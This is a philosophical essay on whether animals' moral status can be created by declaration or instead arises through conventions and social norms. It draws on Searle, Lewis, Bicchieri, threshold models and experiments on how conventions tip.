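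These findings are evidence against the idea that people give moral answers only to questions about harm, justice and rights. But they do not support the view that someone can establish moral status by declaring it. If some people think that no authority can change even rules about religion and table manners, then an authority can settle fewer matters by decree than Turiel supposed.

Some psychologists defend the link between morality and harm. Royzman and colleagues (2011) report an earlier finding that people's beliefs about harm, broadly understood, predicted whether they moralised spitting at the dinner table or incest between siblings better than negative feelings such as disgust did. On this view, people resist authority where they think they see a victim. A manager could still forbid her staff to hit the office toaster, and they might all obey. But if she later lifted the rule, nobody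 would think the toaster had lost anything. Her authority would have changed how people treat the toaster without leading anyone to recognise it as having moral status.

More recently, the philosopher Sackris has questioned whether moral judgment corresponds to a distinctive mental process, and has explored what would follow from abandoning the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Gorr's argument could still hold, because it requires people to reject the idea that one person's declaration settles who matters, and they can do that even if rules in general don't divide neatly into two kinds.

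### Religious leaders, judges and moral experts

In some communities, people do hold the kind of office that the neighbour lacks. Gorr allows for this when she contrasts everyday morality with the law and with some religious traditions. Suppose the members of a sect accept that their leader decides which creatures count morally. If she announces that cows count from today, and means to make it so, she meets all four of Searle's conditions. Within the sect, her words create a status that brings duties with it. A declaration of moral status is therefore possible in principle, but it fails where the conventions give nobody the power to make one.

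The leader has power only within her sect, however. People outside it have no more reason to obey her than to obey the neighbour, although the duties that come with moral status are supposed to bind everyone. Many religious leaders also claim much less power than she does. Searle counts God's "Let there be light" as a declaration, making an exception for it because God needs no human institution. A believer might similarly think that God gave animals their moral status. On this view, a priest who says that animals matter is reporting what God has done, and he could be mistaken.

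Judges also hold real offices, but their power is over legal status. If a court declared a chimpanzee to be a legal person, her keepers would immediately have new legal duties. Ludwig notes that legal norms apply only within a legal system's jurisdiction, so the ruling would not bind people in other countries. People within the court's jurisdiction could obey the ruling and still ask whether the chimpanzee already had moral status before it.

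Deference to moral experts challenges Gorr's claim about justification. Someone who has never studied the ethics of eating fish may accept a philosopher's view because she trusts him, without knowing his reasons. So a moral claim can spread among people who could not justify it themselves, as long as they believe somebody could.

But trusting an expert is different from giving him the power to declare. If a doctor wrongly tells a man that his leg is broken, the leg is still not broken, whereas an umpire's mistaken call can still put a runner out. The woman who trusts the philosopher treats him like the doctor. If she learned that his argument rested on a mistake about fish, she would think he had been wrong, and perhaps that she should change her mind. Deference would threaten Gorr's argument only if a community trusted an expert so completely that it no longer cared whether he was right,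 which would give him the same kind of office as the leader of the sect.

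## Whether declarations explain how collective acceptance comes about

Nobody can have the power to declare anything under a convention until that convention exists. In his 2017 book on institutions, Ludwig describes a second use of declarations that fits this situation. The speaker offers her declaration provisionally, and it succeeds only if other people accept it. Suppose some friends on a beach are inventing a game, and one of them points to a piece of driftwood and says "That's the goal." No rule gives her the power to make it one. The driftwood becomes the goal if the others start kicking the ball at it, but not if they ignore her and go for a swim.

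A provisional declaration is a proposal that others may accept or ignore. Gorr thinks this may be closest to what Coeckelbergh has in mind, and it does suit Coeckelbergh's view better than the officiant's kind of declaration. Anyone can propose that a society should count pigs as mattering for their own sake, so the speaker needs no special position. Conflicting proposals don't leave matters unsettled, as the parents' conflicting names for their baby did, because people can accept one and reject the other. Hearers can also ask for reasons before they decide. Most of Gorr's objections to individual declarations are therefore weak against provisional ones.

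She objects that provisional declarations don't explain why people accept them. If a man proposes to his girlfriend and she says yes, they are engaged because she said yes, so explaining the engagement means explaining why she did. His proposal mattered, since she might never have raised the subject herself, but he would have used the same words if she had been about to refuse. Likewise, a woman might announce in the same words in two villages that pigs matter, and convince everyone in one and nobody in the other. Something other than her words must explain the difference.

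*Declarations and Status Functions*, a chapter of Ludwig's book, concludes that people often use declarations to give things a status, but don't need to. They do need collective acceptance, which Ludwig explains in terms of their intentions.

### What accepting a status involves

On Ludwig's account, a population accepts a rule when enough of its members intend that they should follow it together. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's book, Bratman reports that Searle requires less. For Searle, it is roughly enough if people believe, and believe of one another, that certain things or persons play certain roles. Bratman thinks Ludwig's requirement is too strong, because a judge who does her job purely for the salary, without caring whether the legal system works, is still a judge. He suggests a middle position, on which some people favour the rule and others follow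 it for reasons the first group gives them, such as pay or the threat of punishment.

Bratman's suggestion fits moral status well. A farmer might think of pigs as machines for making bacon but handle them gently because his buyers insist on it. He could take part in his society's acceptance that pigs matter without believing it himself. But some people still have to believe it, and they have to be numerous or powerful enough to give him a reason to go along. The woman on the beach can bring about acceptance in seconds because her friends don't mind which object is the goal, whereas farmers and people who eat bacon do mind whether pigs matter.

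### Tsohatzidis's dilemma

Tsohatzidis argues that Searle's definition of a declaration is inconsistent with his requirement of collective acceptance. Searle holds that a declaration makes something so just by representing it as so, but also that no institutional fact exists unless a community accepts it. If a speaker's words change nothing until the community accepts them, she hasn't made a declaration by Searle's definition. Tsohatzidis concludes that Searle must either stop requiring acceptance or admit that declarations are not essential to institutional facts.

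Tsohatzidis sees one way to avoid the problem, which is to say that some institutional facts depend only on acceptance and others only on declarations. Searle can't say this, because he wants a single explanation of all institutional facts.

Searle has a partial answer to the dilemma. The officiant's words also depend on acceptance, but people accepted the institution of marriage, and her role in it, long before the wedding. Her words are therefore enough even if nobody accepts this particular marriage. This answer doesn't help with a provisional declaration, because people haven't yet accepted what the speaker is declaring. The dilemma is therefore most serious where a society does not yet recognise a being, which is the case the performative view was meant to explain.

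Using declarations to explain collective acceptance may also be circular. Tsohatzidis points out that in 1999 Searle described declarations of this sort as possible only because institutions outside language already exist. If so, such declarations can't have created the first of those institutions. Gouvea similarly argues, in *Departing from Searle in the Metaphysics of Institutions*, that the speaker's authority and the convention that her words count as a declaration both depend on rules that people already recognise. An earlier declaration may have given her the authority, but she keeps it only as long as people go on recognising the rule.

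### Institutions that nobody declared

In *Whatever You Say*, his New Republic review of Searle's 2010 book, the philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that declarations are often unnecessary. He thinks conventions can be "slow growths" that develop as people living together notice that they all gain by cooperating. He cites David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without promising each other anything. Prien and colleagues also argued in 2010 that large groups can reach collective agreement without declarations. Coeckelbergh himself once held a similar view about moral status. In 2014 he wrote that membership of the moral community has to develop over time and that people cannot simply declare it.

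Most of Blackburn's examples are practices that benefit everyone who takes part. A rower gets across the lake, and a trader gets money he can spend. It is less obvious what people gain by recognising the moral status of pigs. Blackburn's objection shows that institutions can arise without a declaration, but it leaves open whether this kind of recognition arises in the same way.

Smit and Buekens argue in *How to Do Things Without Words* that declarations, when they work, do so by changing people's incentives, usually by revealing what the speaker is going to do. When a dean says "The meeting is adjourned", everyone learns that she will no longer enforce the meeting's rules or carry out its decisions. Since she is the main person who does these things, there is no longer much point in acting as if the meeting were still going on. She could achieve the same by saying "From now on I won't carry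 out anything you decide", which only states her intention.

Their account also explains when declarations fail. A government can usually get people to use its banknotes because nearly everyone has to pay taxes and fines, and the government accepts its own notes as payment. During hyperinflation, people may switch to a foreign currency or to goods that are easy to sell. The legal tender declaration is still printed on the notes, but people no longer have enough reason to act on it.

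In another of their examples, the survivors of a shipwreck have some salt but no money. One of them might declare "Salt is money", or say "I'll use this as money", and either way the others might start trading with it. Or nobody might say anything, but a few people might accept salt in exchange for fish because they know that others will want it. That gives others more reason to accept it, and eventually everybody does. Smit and Buekens conclude that a declaration is only one of several ways to arrive at the same institution.

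Nobody is in the dean's position with respect to pigs. If one woman announces that she will treat pigs as mattering, she tells others what she will do, but most people's reasons for buying bacon don't depend on her. Her announcement could still matter if many others were waiting for somebody to go first, but then their existing willingness would be a large part of what explains the collective acceptance.

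Gouvea gives an example in which people accept a status that nobody has declared. An old judge rambles while officiating at a wedding, and the guests mistake something he says for the declaration of marriage. The couple kiss, everyone cheers, and the judge is too embarrassed to correct them. Gouvea thinks the couple now count as married. A lawyer might disagree, and the guests still believe there was a declaration. His other example avoids both problems. After seeing many people die on a mountain, those who live nearby could come to treat it as sacred and let only a chosen few visit it, without anyone declaring it sacred.

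### What has the same form as a declaration?

Searle can reply by pointing to his example of Sally the boss, where nobody announced anything but her colleagues' behaviour had "the same logical structure" as a declaration. Gouvea notes that Searle, in his 2010 book, says people can even create a status by thinking about an object in the right way.

Searle's account makes it hard to say what doesn't count as a speech act. He describes giving three people in a pub their beers by pushing the glasses towards them, and he calls this a speech act. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in The New York Review of Books, asks what act would not be one by this standard. A man who sits down in a pub gets a temporary right to his chair, but he hardly performs a speech act by sitting. McGinn also argues that if thoughts are enough, Searle has retreated to the much weaker claim that people can't have an institution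 such as marriage without the concept of it.

Tieffenbach defends a narrower version of Searle's claim in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*. A man might push a beer away because it disgusts him, or push it across the table to give it to a friend. The movement is the same, but only the second is meant to let somebody know that the beer has a new owner. Unlike pain, which can exist without anybody else knowing, a declaration has to reach other people to take effect. On this reading, someone must communicate the new status, but not necessarily in words. Tieffenbach accepts the odd consequence that speech is not so essential to speech acts.

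This version has real content, so it can have counterexamples. A man who trades his fish for salt because he expects to be able to pass the salt on isn't telling anyone that salt has a new status. Smit and Buekens expect Searle to reply that the first such exchange amounts to accepting an implicit declaration that salt is money. They see no reason to describe it that way. Traders can use salt as money once they know what other people will accept in exchange. Creatures unable to understand declarations could do the same, so the implicit declaration does nothing to explain the traders' behaviour.

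If Searle went back to the wider version, on which any suitable representation has the form of a declaration, his account would explain very little about how recognition arises. If most people in a society recognise that pigs matter, they represent pigs as mattering, whether a book, a film or a visit to a farm convinced them. Gorr calls the wider claim trivial. Hindriks (2013), in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, similarly argues that Searle exaggerates the role of language in institutions, and that his notion of a status function declaration "confuses more than it enlightens".

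One could defend Searle's theory as an account of what institutions consist of rather than how they began, just as a chemist can say what water is made of without explaining how a particular lake formed. This defence may answer some of his critics, although Searle also says that these representations create institutions "in their initial form". It doesn't help the theory explain how a society that ignored pigs came to recognise their moral status.

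### Four tests for a declaration

Suppose somebody claims that a declaration brought about recognition in a particular society. The four tests below come from neither Searle nor his critics. They are a proposal about what the claim would have to pass:

1. Somebody made a declaration. The speaker meant to give the beings a status by saying that they had it, and wasn't only stating what she took to be true already.
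2. The declaration came before most people accepted the status.
3. Without the declaration, people would not have accepted the status, or would have accepted it much later.
4. People accepted the status because someone had declared it, and not because of the reasons or information that the declaration carried.

The driftwood case passes all of these tests. The woman meant to make the driftwood the goal, and nobody had treated it as one before. Without her, the others would probably have picked something else, because there was nothing special about that piece of wood and their only reason to choose it was that she had.

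A declaration can fail the third test and still be a cause of collective acceptance. Smit and Buekens describe a man called Bob who adopts a stray dog and announces "I hereby name him 'Kiko'." The announcement causes his friends to call the dog Kiko, because they want to use the same name as each other and Bob will be the one introducing the dog to people. But if Bob had just started calling the dog Kiko, his friends would soon have copied him. To show that a declaration was important, a historian would have to show that the same acceptance would not soon have come about without it.

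The fourth test depends on whether people would have had the same reasons if nobody had declared anything. It can't fail a declaration just for working by giving people reasons, because if Smit and Buekens are right, every declaration works that way. Bob's friends have a reason to say "Kiko" only because he has chosen that name. But a person who stops eating pigs after hearing that they feel pain has a reason that doesn't depend on anyone having told her.

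Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* illustrates the difference. Coeckelbergh says its words helped change the situation of some animals, even though Singer wrote as if he were reporting facts. The book appeared before there was wide concern about farmed animals and may well have made that concern come sooner, so it has a fair chance of passing the second and third tests. But Gorr attributes its influence to Singer's arguments. If Singer had published only the sentence "Animals have moral status", he would have convinced hardly anyone, so on this account the book fails the fourth test. It also fails the first, unless Singer meant to confer a status, not just persuade readers that animals already had one.

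Moral status is likely to fail the fourth test in most cases. Anyone who accepted purely on somebody's declaration that pigs matter would have to be as indifferent to which animals matter as the friends on the beach were to which object was the goal. People can be that deferential, as members of a religious sect might be towards their leader, but most people who have changed their minds about animals don't fit that description.

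### Many small acts instead of one declaration

Gorr leaves it to others to develop a reading of Coeckelbergh based on Butler. Coeckelbergh does not seem to have published a reply to Gorr, but such a reading is probably his best defence. On this reading, people build up animals' moral status together by repeating many small acts, rather than conferring it in a single declaration. A vet asks for a dog's name before asking what is wrong with him. A father tells his daughter to say sorry to the cat. A journalist writes about a pig "who" escaped from a lorry, where an earlier journalist would have written "which". In each case someone treats an animal as though it already mattered, which makes it slightly more normal for the next person to do the same.

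This defence avoids several of the objections. The people involved need no authority over anyone, and they need not intend to create a status. The father, for example, may only want his daughter to be polite. Blackburn's point about slow growth is no longer an objection, because the defender agrees with it. It would also be unfair to demand that any one of these acts pass the four tests, since the acts are supposed to produce recognition together. The defender has to show instead that recognition would have failed, or come much later, without such acts.

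Repetition also helps to explain how a status lasts. Gouvea points out that a spoken declaration is over in a few seconds, so something else must maintain the status afterwards. Searle answers that people maintain it by continuing to use the vocabulary. Gouvea replies that institutions die out even though people go on using the words for them. People still talk about serfs, for example, though serfdom has gone. Searle could respond that talking about serfs in a history lesson is different from calling a man your serf. But that response relies on what people do with the word, and a theory like Butler's already includes what people do. Such a theory implies that if vets and parents stopped acting as though animals mattered, the status would fade, whatever words they used.

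Repetition explains change less well. People have treated pigs as food for thousands of years, and on this theory all those acts should have made it harder for anyone to see pigs differently. A defender can say that people sometimes depart from the pattern, but then the departure needs explaining. Perhaps someone got to know a pig, or read about what pigs can feel. Gorr makes this point about robots, saying that the discovery of a new capacity could change how people talk about them. Repeated acts might then spread the recognition after something else had started it.

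A defender of this reading also has to give up the claim that moral status comes from declarations. The journalist who refers to the pig as "who" doesn't thereby make it true that the pig matters, and neither would ten thousand journalists, unless other people came to accept it. The defender can still claim that people's words and conduct gradually lead others to recognise animals. That is plausible, but it sounds very like an account based on convention, in which the vet asks for the dog's name because owners expect it, and the asking sustains that expectation.

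One difference remains in what the repetition does to the people who take part. A convention can work well while everyone's underlying wishes stay the same. A British driver who moves to France starts to drive on the right because everybody else does, but she doesn't come to care about the right-hand side, and if she goes home she will switch back without regret. By contrast, if Butler is right about what performances do to the performer, a girl who has to keep apologising to the cat may grow into a woman who is upset when cats get hurt, even when nobody is there to see her reaction. The acts would then have changed what she privately believes, as well as what she expects of other people.

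Researchers could look for this effect in people who give up meat for reasons unrelated to animals, such as health or cost. If these people later came to think that animals matter more, that would be some evidence that acting as though animals count can lead people to believe it. The evidence would not be conclusive, because people who no longer eat animals have also lost a motive for thinking that animals don't matter, and might change their minds for that reason alone.

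## How a shared practice of recognition forms without a declaration

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, thought that people came to leave one another's possessions alone in much the same way that two rowers come to row in time. The rowers get nowhere unless they pull together, so each adjusts his stroke to the other's, though neither proposes a rhythm. Similarly, each person sees that everyone would be safer if nobody took anyone else's things, and he holds back once he trusts the others to do so. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Hume considered the objection that this rule may not look like a convention, because it developed slowly and people learned it partly by suffering when others broke it. He replied that the slow growth is how people become confident of one another's future conduct, and that they hold back only because of that confidence.

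Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) points out that property differs from rowing. A rower who stops pulling stops moving, but a thief may keep what he takes. Sparing pigs is more like property, since a farmer who goes back to cramped crates saves money whether or not his neighbours do the same. If recognition of pigs is a convention, we need to explain why people keep to it when each of them could save money by dropping it.

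### Lewis's definition

In 1969 Lewis turned Hume's idea into a definition, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls arguably still the received view in philosophy. In *Convention*, Lewis gives an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to let the original caller ring back, and newcomers heard about the practice or picked it up.

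The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to it.
3. Everyone has about the same preferences regarding the possible combinations of actions.
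4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, and everyone would prefer that everyone conform to that one, as long as at least all but one did.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

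The fourth clause explains why a convention lasts. When the system cut off a call in Oberlin, each person wanted to follow the practice and wanted the other to follow it too, because otherwise they couldn't finish talking. The clause also excludes some practices in which people's interests conflict. Lewis imagines nasty people who dress like the majority but hope that a few others won't, so that they have somebody to sneer at. Even if they all end up in the same clothes, he doesn't call it a convention. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. If people in Oberlin had started out with the older person ringing back, they would all have wanted to stick to that.

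A convention can form without anyone announcing it. People may coordinate once by luck, remember what worked, and do it again because they expect the others to remember it too. Lewis also describes four campers who agree to look for firewood in four different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has replaced one of them. Each camper still searches in his usual direction because he knows the others will search elsewhere. So even a practice that starts with an explicit agreement may continue because people expect each other to follow it.

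Suppose that nobody in a certain village kicks dogs. This easily satisfies the first two clauses of the definition of a convention, that everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. The fourth, that people want everyone to conform, is plausible, since villagers who don't kick dogs usually want the last dog-kicker to stop. The fifth is much harder to satisfy, because it requires an alternative practice that villagers would want to follow if the others did. A villager who loves dogs would not want to kick them even if everyone else started to.

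### Settling into a pattern

Lewis defines conventions by what people expect and prefer. Jankovic and Ludwig (2022), in *Conventions and Status Functions*, describe a kind of convention that consists of intentions instead. Their example is a book club that meets on Thursdays at 8 pm. At first, some members come at 7:45 so that the discussion can start at 8, while others come at 8 and take a quarter of an hour to settle in. Either time would suit everyone, but they dislike waiting. Eventually they all come at 8, perhaps because they discussed it or perhaps because they settled into a pattern.

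The club then has what Jankovic and Ludwig call an "effective coordinating agreement". Each member intends that they follow a certain plan together whenever they meet, and a different plan would have achieved the same end about equally well. The members would have formed these intentions if they had sincerely agreed to come at 8, but the intentions are enough, however the members arrived at them.

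A driver can satisfy Lewis's definition of a convention by keeping right purely to avoid a crash, without thinking of it as something drivers do together. A member of the book club, by contrast, would say "We arrive at 8." Recognition of moral status often seems to involve this kind of "we", as when a mother tells her son "We don't kick dogs."

Jankovic and Ludwig's account also requires participants to know less than Lewis's does. Alex can hold out his hand to Farah, intending that they shake hands, without being confident that she will take it. This suits a practice that is just beginning, because the first people to treat pigs differently can't know whether anyone will join them.

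Jankovic and Ludwig's account works less well for the question of which beings have moral status. Two people can play chess with bottle caps, but the rules of chess don't specify which cap is a pawn, so the players have to agree on one. Jankovic and Ludwig think a pawn or a banknote can do its job only if people collectively accept it, because many things could fill the role and people have to pick the same ones. If moral status were like that, a community would need some moral patients and would have to choose them, and toasters might do as well as pigs. Hardly anyone thinks of moral status this way. The account is more plausible for the details of a practice, such as how much space a pig should have, where several standards might work and people need to agree on one.

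### What "moral status" might abbreviate

*Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) argues that an institution is a rule that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. Without the incentive, a rule may be ignored. In May 2010, ten French ministers proposed to repeal a 1799 law that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce the law for a long time. Incentives without a rule aren't enough either. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, they fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies avoid worse fights this way, but they can't switch to a different arrangement as people can, because people represent rules in symbols and can make up new ones.

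Hindriks and Guala apply this to a simple form of property. Two people want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If neither uses it, each gets 1. If only one uses it, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. They can avoid fighting by letting whoever arrived first use the land. Hindriks and Guala state this as a rule that the first person to occupy a piece of land has the sole right to use it.

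The rule doesn't contain the word "property". Hindriks and Guala introduce the word by splitting the rule in two:

- If someone is the first to occupy a piece of land, it is her property.
- If land is someone's property, she alone has the right to use it.

When the word "property" is used to split the rule in two, the first half gives the conditions for having that status and the second describes what having it involves. Together the halves form a rule of Searle's type, "X counts as Y", but they require the same behaviour as the original rule. Anyone can recover that rule by removing the word "property" and rejoining the halves. Hindriks and Guala conclude that "counts as" rules are ordinary rules of conduct with a name added.

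"Moral status" could be a name of this kind. Suppose people in a village follow the rule that if an animal can suffer, nobody may hurt it without a good reason. They could split the rule as follows:

- If an animal can suffer, it has moral status.
- If an animal has moral status, nobody may hurt it without a good reason.

A real practice would include many more rules, about feeding, killing and rescuing animals, so a short name for the whole bundle would be useful. The same bundle could also have different entry conditions in different societies, just as squirrel pelts were money in medieval Finland and coins were money elsewhere. One society might require that a being can suffer, and another that it has a soul.

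If "moral status" is shorthand for a set of rules about how to treat an animal, a society can recognise the moral status of pigs by following those rules before anyone has a word for it. Someone who later said "Fish have moral status too" would be proposing to extend the same rules to fish, and her listeners would know roughly what she was asking of them.

But rules of conduct are only part of what the term means. People who shared Kant's view of cruelty could follow the village's rule without thinking that a dog matters for its own sake. The term can abbreviate a practice of recognising moral status only if it also covers the reason for the conduct, which is that hurting the dog is bad for the dog.

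### Searle's reply

Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejects the whole approach. The solution to the land game is a pair of instructions, which tell each player to use the land if she arrived first and not to use it otherwise. Searle objects that an owner has a *right* to use her land, rather than an instruction to use it, and he accuses Hindriks and Guala of adding the word "right" to their summary of the instructions without justification.

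Searle also compares driving with promising. Leaving the police aside, his only reason for driving on the right in the United States is that everyone else does, but he has to keep a promise even if most people break theirs. He concludes that no account of how people adjust to one another's behaviour can explain obligations. He doesn't think Hume's rowers have created an institution.

The comparison with promising applies well to moral status. If someone asks a woman why she doesn't kick dogs, she will probably say that it hurts them, not that nobody else in the village does it. If the others started, she would think her reason was as good as before. But the reasons people give for following a practice may differ from what keeps it going. Searle agrees with Kant that promising would disappear if everybody always broke their promises. The institution depends on what people generally do, even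 though each person's obligation doesn't. A village's recognition of dogs might depend on general conduct in the same way.

His objection about rights is less of a problem for the idea that "property" is an abbreviation. Even if a rule about land has to mention rights from the start, we can still split it in two and put it back together, and "property" is still only a name. But the attempt to derive the right from the instructions fails. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), their response to Searle and other critics, Hindriks and Guala say that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories of what makes norms binding. That seems right here, since we can explain how people came to follow a rule against hurting pigs without explaining why the rule binds them.

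### When regard for pigs pays

A hypothetical example shows how such a practice could last even though it costs people money. Villagers are deciding whether to show regard for pigs by refusing to buy cheap pork from farms that use crates. Refusing costs each villager $c$ in higher prices. Every villager cares about pigs to some extent, and acting on that concern is worth $b$ to each. They also like approval, which is worth $s$ times the share of villagers who behave as they do.

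If a share $p$ of the village shows regard, a villager who joins them gets $b - c + sp$. One who doesn't gets $s(1 - p)$. Showing regard is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - b}{2s}$$

Suppose $c$ is 3, $b$ is 1 and $s$ is 4, which makes the threshold 75%. If 70% of the village shows regard, each of them would do better to stop, and the practice collapses as they drop out. If everyone comes to care a bit more about pigs, so that $b$ rises to 2, the threshold falls to 62.5%, and the same 70% is enough to draw in everybody else. The villagers still don't care enough to pay the higher price for the pigs' sake alone, but approval makes up the difference, so a practice can survive even when dropping it would save everyone money.

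Approval can also prevent a practice from starting. If $b$ is 4, everyone in the village cares enough about pigs to pay the extra 3. But the threshold is still 37.5%, so if almost nobody shows regard, nobody will want to begin. This is the town in which everyone privately believes that pigs matter and nobody acts on it. People can only go by what they think their neighbours do, so a mistaken belief about that could keep the town stuck unless something such as a public announcement corrected it.

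The formula gives everyone's approval equal weight, but most people care more about what their friends think than about what the whole village thinks. A tenth of the villagers might keep sparing pigs for years if they mostly ate with each other.

### A crowd of one hundred

People also differ in how much they care, so they have different thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with different thresholds for rioting. One will riot even if nobody else does, another will riot if one other person does, a third needs two others, and so on up to somebody who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

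Granovetter then changed one person, so that the man who needed one other rioter now needs two. The first person breaks a window as before, but one rioter is no longer enough for anyone else, so nobody joins him. The two crowds are almost identical, but somebody who saw only the results would probably think one was a violent mob and the other a peaceful crowd with one troublemaker.

Two villages could likewise have almost the same opinions about pigs, yet only one might come to recognise their moral status. If a woman makes the same speech in both and succeeds in only one, the main difference might be a single person who was willing to go second. Granovetter's crowd is unusually sensitive to one person's choice, though, because exactly one person has each threshold. If five people in a village were willing to go second, it wouldn't matter much if one of them changed his mind.

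### Experiments on naming faces

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether a convention can form with nobody in charge. According to their paper *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), earlier experimenters had all assumed that people needed help from institutions, such as leaders or rewards for agreeing as a whole group. Centola and Baronchelli removed these and recruited online groups of 24 to 96 people to play a game in pairs. Both players saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. As The Daily Pennsylvanian's *the name game* (2015) explains, they earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Then they played again with somebody else. They didn't know the group's size or which names were popular in it.

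One name took over when partners were drawn at random from the whole group, but different names survived in different parts of the group when people played only with a few fixed neighbours. Nobody had proposed the winning name to the group, or could have, and the players were only trying to guess what their next partner would type. So large groups can reach a shared practice without a declaration, at least when people meet widely enough and have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

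In *Team shows how 'spontaneous' social norms emerge* (2015), a University of Pennsylvania press release, Centola said he next wanted to know how small a "committed minority" could be and still change what everyone did. He and three colleagues published an answer in 2018, based on a study of 194 people in ten groups. They let each group settle on a name, then introduced confederates who pushed a different one. *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* (Centola, 2018) explains that the confederates kept entering the alternative until the game ended, however often it failed to match. The new name took over in groups where confederates made up about a quarter or more of the members, and the old name survived in the rest.

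The 62.5% in the village is the share of people who must have joined before the next person gains by joining. The 25% in the experiment is much lower, but it is the share who never give in, and who convert others one meeting at a time until the majority has changed. The new name was also no harder to use than the old one. Centola and his colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, so there is no reason to think that a quarter of a country's population could change how it treats pigs.

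James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler made it more costly to differ from the group in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021). Their participants settled on one of two options, and the researchers then gradually changed the payoffs until the other option was better for the group. Anyone who switched early paid a penalty. A threshold model like the one for the village correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon its old choice. Many groups stayed with a choice that had become bad for them. This happened even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain.

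The labels on the options can also affect whether a group changes its convention. Around the 2020 American elections, Sönke Ehret and colleagues ran an experiment, reported in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022), that gave groups a reason to settle on one option and later a reason to move to another. Groups moved quickly to the new option when the labels were neutral. With partisan political images as labels, they never settled on it and kept losing money by disagreeing, although the payoffs were the same. If meat-eating became a badge of political identity, a committed minority might find it much harder to change what others eat than to change the name others give a face.

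### What the games leave out

Players in the naming game wanted to match their partners, and none cared whether "Mary" was the face's real name. A player who had typed "Mary" for half an hour had no reason to blame a stranger for preferring "Jane". The games are therefore good evidence about two parts of recognition, conduct and expectations about others, but much weaker evidence about private belief and blame.

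Andreoni and his colleagues also decided what the participants stood to gain, so they could make a new option more attractive by changing a number. People in a village develop concern for pigs without an experimenter, perhaps by visiting a farm, reading a book or keeping a pig. Models of this kind show what happens once concern has risen from 1 to 2, but can't explain why it rose.

The losing option in these games didn't hurt anybody outside the group, either. An experiment closer to moral status would let the participants' choices affect an animal or an absent person. Once a group had settled on considerate treatment, the researchers could move some of its members to a group that treated the animal badly. Participants who quickly adopted the new group's habits would seem to have learned only a convention. Those who held out even when it put them at a disadvantage might have come to believe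 that the animal mattered, or might have believed it all along, so the researchers would also have to ask participants at the start whether they believed it.

### Is it arbitrary which beings count?

People who recognise a being's moral status rarely think that they could just as well have done the opposite. A villager who loves dogs doesn't think that her neighbours could just as well have settled on kicking them. This is a serious objection to calling recognition a convention in Lewis's sense.

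People may follow a convention without realising that there are alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that their language is the only possible one. Burge thinks that they still speak it by convention. Similarly, people who keep dogs and eat pigs often feel that the difference is obvious, although people elsewhere eat both. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely a given outcome was to emerge. On this view, it might be fairly arbitrary which animals a society favours, but hardly arbitrary that parents protect their children.

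Separate societies can apparently come to recognise the same beings without there being a truth for them to discover. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) had groups of different sizes sort ambiguous images into categories. Small groups ended up with very different categories, but large groups that had no contact with each other arrived at similar ones, even though there was no correct way to sort the images.

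Burge's example still doesn't fully answer the objection. Another language would have served his isolated society about as well. A village where people kick dogs may suit its human inhabitants about as well as one where they don't, but it is much worse for the dogs. Whether the two villages' practices are "about as good" therefore depends on whether the dogs' interests count, which is what people disagree about when they disagree about moral status. So nobody can show that recognising dogs is arbitrary without assuming that their interests don't count.

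The account of social norms in Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) fits recognition better. A social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow because they believe others both follow it and think it ought to be followed. Unlike a convention, it doesn't need an equally good alternative. Bicchieri also distinguishes the two by whether people are tempted to break them. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody wants to drive on the left, but people are often tempted to break a norm against stealing, or against buying cheap pork, and they resist partly because others would disapprove.

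Lewis thought that conventions tend to attract blame. Someone who breaks one does something that the others didn't want and that he himself had no good reason to do, so they are likely to reproach or distrust him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this shows only a tendency, because people could share a convention in Lewis's sense and never reproach anyone. For Bicchieri, a rule is a norm partly because people believe that others think they ought to follow it. Collective recognition also requires people to expect something of one another, so it is closer to a norm than to a convention.

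A woman who would still spare dogs if the whole village started kicking them is acting from moral conviction rather than following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because her preference doesn't depend on what others do or think. In the village with the pigs, where $c$ is 3 and $s$ is 4, someone like her would act alone only if her concern were worth more than 7. A few such people may be enough to start a practice, which the others then keep up largely because of the norm.

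### Beings that take no part

Both of Hume's rowers benefit from rowing in time, and each can see that the other does. A pig benefits if people stop using crates, but it doesn't know about the practice and can't help to maintain it. There can still be a convention or norm about pigs, because the people who share a practice can be different from the beings it concerns. The villagers coordinate with each other on how to treat pigs.

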